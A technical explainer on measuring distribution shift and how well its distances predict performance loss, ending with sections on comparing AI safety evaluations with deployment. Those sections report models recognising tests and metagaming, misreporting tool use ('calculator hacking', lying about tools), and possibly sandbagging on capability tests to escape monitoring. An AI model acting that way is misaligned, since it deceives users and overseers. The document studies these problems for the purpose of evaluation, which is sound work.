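Small differences between environments can build up over an episode. Suppose an agent follows the same policy in P and Q, starts from the same distribution of states, and gets the same reward for the same state and action. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Let V(s) be the agent's expected return in Q starting from state s.

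Now imagine an episode that follows P for t steps and Q afterwards. With t = 0 it is an ordinary episode in Q, and as t grows it approaches an episode in P. Extending the P part by one step changes how a single next state is drawn, so the expected return changes by

γ^(t+1) × E_P [ average of V over next states in P − average of V over next states in Q ]

The outer average is over the states and actions that the agent reaches in P after t steps. If the two inner averages never differ by more than δ, adding up the changes gives

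|return in P − return in Q| ≤ (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × δ = δ × γ / (1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright. It never falls in P, but in Q it falls with probability 0.01 at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100 in P and about 50.3 in Q. V is 50.3 for an upright robot and 0 for a fallen one, so the next-state averages differ by 0.01 × 50.3, or 0.503. Multiplying this by 99 gives 49.7, which is exactly the difference in returns.

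This calculation used V, which an engineer normally learns only by running the robot in Q. If V is unknown but rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 100, so δ is at most 100 times the total variation between next states. For the falling robot, this limits the performance loss to 99, when the largest possible loss is 100. For the earlier simulator, whose position predictions are off by 0.14 standard deviations, total variation is about 0.056 per step and the limit is about 560.

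The actual loss in the simulator example may be very small. If the robot corrects a small position error at its next step, V is nearly the same at both positions and δ is close to 0. An engineer who wants a useful limit on the loss therefore has to know which differences the robot can recover from. Swapping P and Q in the argument lets the engineer estimate V in the simulator, where this is easy, but the outer average is then over states that the robot reaches in the real world.

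### Heart ultrasound: strong correlations from six datasets

These bounds are often too loose to be useful, so researchers also measure how distances and performance vary together. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) trained one network on each of five ultrasound datasets to outline the heart's left ventricle. They tested each network on the other four datasets and on a sixth. They scored the networks with the Dice score, which measures overlap with a reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

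The six datasets form 15 pairs. For each pair, the researchers averaged the Dice scores from the two directions when both were available, and compared the result with five distances: squared MMD, central moment discrepancy (CMD), Jensen–Shannon divergence, KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance averaged over single features. They computed each distance on six sets of hand-designed image features and two learned representations. The table shows three of the strongest results. A negative correlation means networks did worse on more distant datasets.

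| Representation | Distance | Correlation with Dice score | Variance explained on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features of the whole image | CMD | −0.852 | 64% |
| Autoencoder trained to reconstruct images | Wasserstein | −0.830 | 59% |
| Internal features of the outlining networks | Wasserstein | −0.940 | 85% |

No distance was best throughout. MMD was generally strongest on the raw hand-designed features, and CMD was strongest after the researchers normalised image brightness. KL and Jensen–Shannon did worse, but this is weak evidence about those divergences in general. The researchers averaged the histograms of all features before comparing datasets, so neither divergence would change if two features swapped distributions.

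Eight representations and five distances give 40 measures, so some correlations would look strong by chance. For 15 independent pairs, a correlation beyond ±0.51 is significant at the 5% level, and about two of 40 unrelated measures would reach it. A correlation of −0.94 is too strong to explain this way. A more serious problem is that the pairs aren't independent, since each dataset appears in five of them.

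The network trained on one dataset, CAMUS, scored between 0.51 and 0.70 on the other datasets, against 0.93 on CAMUS. When the researchers left CAMUS out, the correlations became much weaker for both learned representations and for several sets of hand-designed features. A single unusual dataset can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose the five pairs that include it lie four standard deviations from the other ten in both distance and Dice score. The overall correlation is then −0.78, even if distance and score are unrelated within each group.

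Averaging the two directions also hides a large asymmetry. The CAMUS network scored 0.51 on a dataset called EchoNet-Dynamic, while the EchoNet-Dynamic network scored 0.79 on CAMUS. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Elyasi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a narrow range of images performs badly on a wider one, and that transfer in the other direction is easier.

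How easily the datasets could be told apart was a poor predictor of lost performance. A linear classifier identified which dataset an image came from with about 97% accuracy, yet the network trained on the Unity dataset scored 0.91 on HMC-QU, almost as high as its 0.92 on Unity.

The researchers also predicted the fall in Dice score for individual images, using many features of the image and of the training dataset. Their best models explained 61% of the variance for test datasets left out of the fitting and 48% for left-out training datasets. In one of the best models, the most useful predictor was the image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

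Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, report similarly strong correlations for wireless data. They judged each distance by how well it predicted a model's performance when the model trained on one dataset and ran on another. For networks that compress descriptions of radio channels, the correlations exceeded 0.85 with distances based on UMAP, which reduces many features to a few while keeping neighbouring points close. For a second task, choosing the direction of a radio beam, they designed a distance that also uses the labels.

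### User prompts: the relation changes with the kind of shift

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* covers many more comparisons. The researchers took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models, and built 192 pairs of training and test settings: 64 separated by time, 56 by type of user and 72 by location. They fine-tuned three language models on each of 27 training sets. For each test setting, they also trained an "oracle" model on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. They then had GPT-4o compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 100 test prompts with the oracle's.

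They measured shift in four ways. MAUVE groups prompts by their embeddings and compares how common each group is among the training prompts and the new ones. A score of 1 means the groups are equally common in both. The Δ-score is the probability that a new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a training prompt is. Without a shift, it is 0.5. The other two measures were perplexity, which measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

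| Settings differ in | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | 0.50 | not run | not run |

As the gap in time grew, the shift and the share of lost comparisons rose. The researchers describe this as a correlation but give no coefficient. They report a similar pattern within the other two kinds of shift. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% for location shifts.

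The relation between distance and performance loss does not hold across different kinds of shift. User groups differ less than time periods do by MAUVE, but models lost performance about twice as often across user groups. The Tokyo–California pair has the same MAUVE as the average time shift, yet the losses were 77% and 44%, respectively. User groups appeared slightly closer together than random splits of the data when measured by perplexity.

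The design of the oracle may explain part of this. For time shifts, the oracle trained on all the data up to the test period, so it shared much of its training distribution with the model it was compared with. For user groups and locations, it trained only on prompts from the test group. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so an oracle for their group may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. A loss rate is also a poor measure of how much worse an answer is, because a model that is slightly worse on every prompt could lose almost every comparison.

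### Text detectors: more distant models were easier to detect

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found correlations in the opposite direction. They trained five neural detectors to distinguish human answers from ChatGPT's, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a machine-written text a higher score than a human-written one.

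They measured the distance between ChatGPT's answers and each new model's by embedding the texts with the language model DeBERTa, reducing each embedding to 64 numbers and fitting normal distributions to the results. The table gives the rank correlation between each distance and the fall in AUROC over 25 combinations of detector and language model. HC3 and ELI5 are collections of questions and answers.

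| Distance | Correlation, HC3 | Correlation, ELI5 | p-value, HC3 | p-value, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.298 | −0.443 | 0.148 | 0.027 |
| 2-Wasserstein or Fréchet | −0.369 | −0.322 | 0.070 | 0.117 |

All the correlations are negative, so detectors tended to lose less performance on the more distant models. On HC3, answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from ChatGPT's but lowered one detector's AUROC by 0.085. Answers from Llama-2-13B were 1.1 nats away and lowered that detector's AUROC by 0.009.

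The evidence for a negative relation is weak. With fitted normal distributions, the Fréchet distance is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance, so the two always rank models in the same order and count as one result. The distances also came from one embedding network, not from each detector, so each collection has only five distinct values of each distance, repeated for all five detectors. The p-value of 0.027 is valid only if the 25 combinations are independent. With five independent points, only a perfect or perfectly reversed order would be significant at the 5% level. Most of the falls in AUROC on HC3 were also below 0.06, so there was little loss to predict. Still, the results don't support the idea that a larger distance means a larger loss.

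### How a larger distance can mean a smaller loss

A hypothetical detector shows how this can happen. It computes two features of each text and flags the text as machine-written if the first is above 0. For the model it was trained on, the features have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, so it flags 84.1% of that model's texts. Three new models differ from this one only in the means of the two features.

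| New model | Means | Distance from the original | Texts flagged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15 points |
| B | 3, 0 | 2 | 99.9% | −16 points |
| C | 1, 3 | 3 | 84.1% | 0 |

Model A is closest but reduces the detector's performance the most, because its texts have moved towards the detector's threshold. Model B's texts have moved away from the threshold and become easier to detect. Model C's texts have changed only in a feature that the detector ignores. The rank correlation between distance and loss is −0.5, even though every distance is exact. Baidya and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, in which the models most like ChatGPT cause the most confusion.

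The details a system ignores may also explain why the ultrasound study found its strongest correlation when it computed distances on the outlining networks' own features. Training encourages these networks to discard details that don't help with the outline, so a distance on their features is less likely to count them. The detector study used a single network's embeddings for all five detectors, and these may emphasise differences that some of the detectors ignore.

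Whether distance predicts a loss of performance also depends on the choice of environments. In the ultrasound study, other datasets lacked much of what the CAMUS network relied on, and the loss grew with distance. Cropping every image to the fan-shaped area of the scan raised the HMC-QU network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.30 to 0.78, so differences in framing had caused much of the loss. A correlation based on badly framed images might not hold for well-framed ones.

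Rough estimates of the distances add further noise. The detector study's formulas use only means and covariances, and a covariance matrix for 64 features has 2,080 distinct entries, which the study estimates from 200 answers per language model. Differences in the distributions' shape that leave the means and covariances unchanged don't affect the computed distances, though they might matter to a detector.

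A correlation from earlier pairs is therefore most useful for a new pair that differs in a similar way, with the same system and representation. Even then, the test should hold out whole datasets rather than single pairs. In the ultrasound study, each dataset in a held-out pair also appeared in four other pairs, so the 85% in the table may be too optimistic for a hospital outside the study.

### A distance weighted by the model's loss

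Another approach is to include the model in the measure. Zhao, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data*, introduced importance divergence (I-Div) in 2024 for a classifier with labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. It starts from the change in average loss and replaces it with an upper limit:

I-Div = E_P [ |r(x) v(x, y) − 1| × loss(x, y) ]

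Here r is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), and v is the probability of label y given x under Q divided by its probability given x under P.

For the day-and-night camera, r is 2/3 by day and 4 at night. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of day frames and 20% of night frames in both environments, so v is 1. I-Div is then 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.066. The actual error rises from 3.8% to 9.2%, a change of 0.054. The total variation bound on the change is 0.3, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's error rates by day or at night.

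The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a small network on the classifier's own internal features to estimate r from both sets of inputs.
2. Choose v. Estimating it properly would take labels from Q, so the method uses values that depend on r and make the estimate of I-Div converge quickly.
3. Average the formula over the labelled data from P.

The substitute for v can't detect a change in the labelling rule, such as the new moderation policy. The average over P also leaves out situations that occur only in Q. If P and Q don't overlap, the exact r is 0 throughout P, and the formula returns the loss in P, however badly the classifier does in Q. If the labelling rule is unchanged and P covers Q, averaging r × loss over P estimates the error in Q directly, so no upper limit is needed.

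Zhao and colleagues tested whether I-Div could separate samples of training data from samples of other image collections, with 100 meaning perfect separation and 50 meaning chance. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, I-Div scored between 94.6 and 100 on collections with different classes. It scored 43 on CIFAR-10.1 and 37 on STL10, which have similar classes, while a deep-kernel version of MMD scored above 90 on both. They count I-Div's low scores as a success, because the classifier was still right on 73% of the CIFAR-10.1 images and 63% of the STL10 images. But being wrong on more than a third of the STL10 images may be unacceptable, and a monitor based on I-Div would not have flagged it.

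I-Div rose as the researchers added noise to images and accuracy fell. When they made adversarial changes to images, accuracy also fell sharply but I-Div stayed flat. They consider this reasonable because people can't see the changes, but it means I-Div did not detect a serious failure. The score also depended on the classifier's design. Random images scored 100 with one network and 73 with another. The people who proposed I-Div produced all these results, using only image classifiers.

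### Confidence and agreement

Some methods estimate the error in Q from the model's outputs, without computing a distance. Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labelled data from P to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of situations in P and 5% of its predictions there have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 12% of its predictions in Q fall below 0.7, the estimated error in Q is 12%. The estimate fails if the classifier is confidently wrong about new situations.

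Agreement-based methods compare two or more classifiers trained for the same task. When two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 12% of situations in Q, at least one has an error rate of 6% or more. This lower bound requires no labels and no assumption about the shift. Disagreement gives no upper bound on error, because both classifiers may make the same mistake. For example, two networks trained on images where cows always appear on grass may give the same wrong label to a cow on a beach.

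Christina Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that agreement can sometimes give an estimate as well as a lower limit. On many image benchmarks, networks' accuracy in Q is close to a linear function of their accuracy in P, after a suitable rescaling. When this holds, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, so an analyst can fit it without labels from Q.

Later work has used these ideas for monitoring as well as estimation. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, base an alarm on disagreement between models. But every estimate of the error made without labels from Q depends on an assumption about the shift. In Leest and colleagues' experiments on the music service, the wrong assumption made the estimates much less accurate.

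Measuring performance on a small labelled sample from Q avoids these assumptions. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) labelled up to 1,000 underwater camera images from each of ten separate days, taken with the same camera at the same depth and location as the training images. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on the original test set to 77% on the new images. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to changes in how each class looked rather than how common it was, so comparing class frequencies would have missed most of the problem. An ensemble of more robust networks reached 83% on the same images.

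The precision of such a check doesn't depend on how far apart P and Q are. If a classifier is wrong on 40 of 400 independent situations from Q, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 7% to 13%. If the 400 were instead images from only a few days, the interval would be wider, because conditions on one day affect many images at once.

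## Comparing safety evaluations with deployment

Before releasing a language model, developers usually test it on harmful requests and count how often it complies. Here P is the distribution of test prompts, and Q is the distribution of prompts that people send after release. Researchers have compared the two by measuring distances between prompts, replaying real conversations, and matching an agent's decisions in tests with its decisions in real work.

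### Red-team prompts and ordinary prompts

A red-team evaluation is an attempt to provoke harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Kaur represented the prompts with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small neural network that produces sentence embeddings.

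| Representation | Similarity within the benchmarks | Similarity between benchmark and user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Neural embedding | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to user prompts. Two very different representations give similar results, so a quirk of one embedding is unlikely to explain the gap. But the ratio partly reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. Cooking questions taken from the user queries would also resemble each other more than they resemble the other queries, even though all the queries came from real use.

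Kaur also computed sliced Wasserstein distances and MMD. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from the user queries and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other, so two tests of harmful requests differ from each other about as much as from ordinary use. Sampling error may account for some of this, because it adds more to the distance between AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) than to their distances from the 9,089 user queries.

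Kaur's main caveat is that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, whereas the benchmarks imitate attacks. Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of deployment, have no prompts in common with ordinary use, and follow the same distribution as the benchmark. The benchmark's total variation distance from deployment is still 0.999. The distance from test prompts to real attacks remains unmeasured because, as far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

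### Replaying real conversations

One way to narrow the gap in inputs is to take the test inputs from deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do this with ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details:

1. Sample conversations from the previous model's traffic and cut each one off after a user message.
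2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Estimate the rate of each known misbehaviour, using a language model with fixed instructions as the grader.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

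The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases and tracks 20 behaviours. The largest gap between predicted and actual rates is a mean-difference distance. Its class F has only 20 functions, one for each behaviour, and each function equals 1 if the grader flags a reply for that behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives some of GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Predicted | Actual |
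|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fabricating facts has the largest of the 20 gaps, at 195 per 100,000, so the distance is about 0.002. The worst prediction in relative terms was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the prediction, but the gap was only 34 per 100,000. A mean-difference distance gives little weight to such an error, so Williams and colleagues mostly report ratios.

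Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Reusing the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

The researchers tested that simple baseline for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. An evaluator doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, and so can't use these results to decide when to trust the simulation over the previous rate.

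A second baseline used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted the results on these prompts into predicted rates, and the simulation's predictions were closer for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). They don't consider this result confirmed, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Across three releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

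They fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

### Where the prediction errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They measured the effect of old inputs by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own, and comparing the rates. They measured the effect of the simulated setting by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies to its own users with its real replies.

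The largest errors came mostly from the setting. If the setting had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software used in production, which they have since fixed. Measuring the distance between the old and new prompts could not have revealed this problem.

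Accuracy still depended on the inputs. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. WildChat is public, so outside evaluators can use it, and predictions based on it still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

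A model may act differently if it can tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read its own transcripts in a fresh session and classify each one as real use or an evaluation. They also checked its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
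|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column is in effect a classifier two-sample test. The share of transcripts classified as tests differs by about 95 percentage points between the scheming tests and real conversations, so the total variation distance between the two transcript distributions is at least about 0.95, apart from sampling error. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

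For replayed conversations, the difference is only 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that replayed and real transcripts are close. The classifier was used to detect signs of a test, and one trained to detect replayed replies might have separated the two kinds of transcript better.

Replaying is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends network requests. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They showed a language model judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it which was real.

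With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find differences. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, and that more capable models are better at noticing these inconsistencies.

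### Agents that did worse in the test than in use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares agents' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in comparable situations in production. All six models had lower success rates in the test. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them.

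The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task. The production cases came from Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the agents' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of production cases.

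The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A model should ignore planted instructions, so one that mistakes a genuine warning for an injection has a reason to ignore the warning.

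These groups could differ in other ways. The more confusing cases might also be harder, for example, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an intervention. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The intervention shows that beliefs about the objective can change the result, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap they explain. The success rate over all test attempts was 46.1%, so even if it had risen to 61.3%, the increase of about 15 points would be less than half the largest gap. The test and production cases were also only approximately matched, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

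The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. Six models provide only limited evidence, but they illustrate how a test can rank models correctly while giving the wrong rate for each.

A model could also perform worse in testing than in deployment. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities to get released or face less monitoring. An evaluator therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when tested.

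### Why close inputs do not guarantee close behaviour

The Wasserstein and MMD bounds multiply the distance by B, which describes how sharply behaviour can change with the input. B can be very large for a model that reacts to small cues.

Suppose a test copies real coding sessions exactly, except that every simulated file listing has an impossible date. In some embedding, the impossible date moves each session by 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance between the test and real use is 0.01. If the agent respects a warning in 50% of test sessions and 80% of real sessions, B is at least 0.3 / 0.01 = 30. An evaluator who assumed B was 1 would have expected the two rates to differ by at most one percentage point, instead of 30.

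Other distances don't solve the problem. An embedding that ignores dates gives a distance of 0. Total variation on the full text is 1, because the date separates the test sessions from the real ones perfectly, and a bound of 1 allows any change in behaviour.

To learn what the cue does, the evaluator has to run the same sessions with and without it. Hsu and Arnesen's intervention is an experiment of this kind. In it, the word "evaluation" had no significant effect but the stated objective did, so the obvious cue may be the wrong one to check.

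For the same reason, we can't infer how wrong a test is from how often a model recognises it. In 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

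### A plan for 2,000 test prompts and 2,000 deployment prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 test prompts and 2,000 prompts sampled at random from a month of deployment, and can run the model on both. A reasonable plan is:

1. Remove duplicates and any formatting that the model never receives. Record which prompts share a template, user or conversation.
2. Compute MMD in two representations, a general text embedding and the model's own, with a bandwidth fixed in advance for each. Compare 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 deployment prompts, then compare two random halves of the deployment sample as a baseline.
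3. Run a permutation test with 999 shuffles, moving whole groups of related prompts together.
4. Train a classifier on half of each sample to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, and measure its balanced accuracy on the other half. Check which features it relies on.
5. Run the model on all 4,000 prompts and grade the replies without showing the grader which sample they came from. Compute the difference in the rate of each named behaviour.
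6. Rerun some test prompts with suspected cues removed, and with different stated objectives.

If the model is already in use, the evaluator should also compare its replayed replies with its logged ones, to check the simulated setting.

Suppose the classifier in step 4 has a balanced accuracy of 90%. Total variation is then at least 0.8, or about 0.78 after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence. The total variation bound therefore can't rule out a difference of 78 percentage points in failure rates, so the evaluator has to rely on steps 5 and 6.

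In step 5, suppose the grader flags 40 replies to test prompts and 10 replies to deployment prompts. The rates are 2% and 0.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points if the prompts are independent. If this is one of 20 behaviours compared, the Bonferroni correction widens the interval to between 0.4 and 2.6 points. The evaluator should use 0.5% as the estimate of the behaviour's rate in deployment, with an interval from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

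Two thousand prompts are too few to reliably detect many of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked. Calculator hacking occurs at a rate of 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, so a sample of that size would contain no cases about half the time. If the grader flags nothing in 2,000 independent replies, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.15%, more than four times the rate of calculator hacking.

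Related prompts raise that upper limit. If the prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the limit is about 0.21% under a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. Kaur recommends reporting both the ordinary limit and one that accounts for clustering.

Evaluators also have to state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card doesn't show what share of responses were harmful. That share matters for comparison with deployment because users receive responses one at a time.

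The evaluator should report the sampling dates, the model version, both representations, the baseline distance, the group sizes, and the counts used to calculate each rate. The table shows how much the evaluator can conclude from some possible results.

| Result | What the evaluator may claim | What the evaluator may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| MMD has a p-value of 0.001 | The prompt distributions differ | The model behaves worse in use |
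| MMD has a p-value of 0.4 | This test found no clear difference | The test represents deployment |
| The classifier's balanced accuracy is 90% | Total variation is at least about 0.78 | The test prompts are unlike real attacks |
| No harmful replies to 2,000 independent test prompts | The rate on prompts like these is below 0.15% | The rate in deployment is below 0.15% |
| No harmful replies to 2,000 independent deployment prompts | The rate in replayed traffic from that month is below 0.15% | The model is safe against rare attacks or in later months |

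All the claims about rates also depend on the grader's accuracy, and those with a numerical limit hold at 95% confidence.

Attacks need a separate sample. If one deployment prompt in a thousand is an attack, 2,000 prompts contain about two, which is too few to estimate a distance. Collecting 200 attacks at random would take about 200,000 prompts. The evaluator could instead sample from conversations flagged by the service's safety filters, but that sample would leave out the attacks the filters missed.
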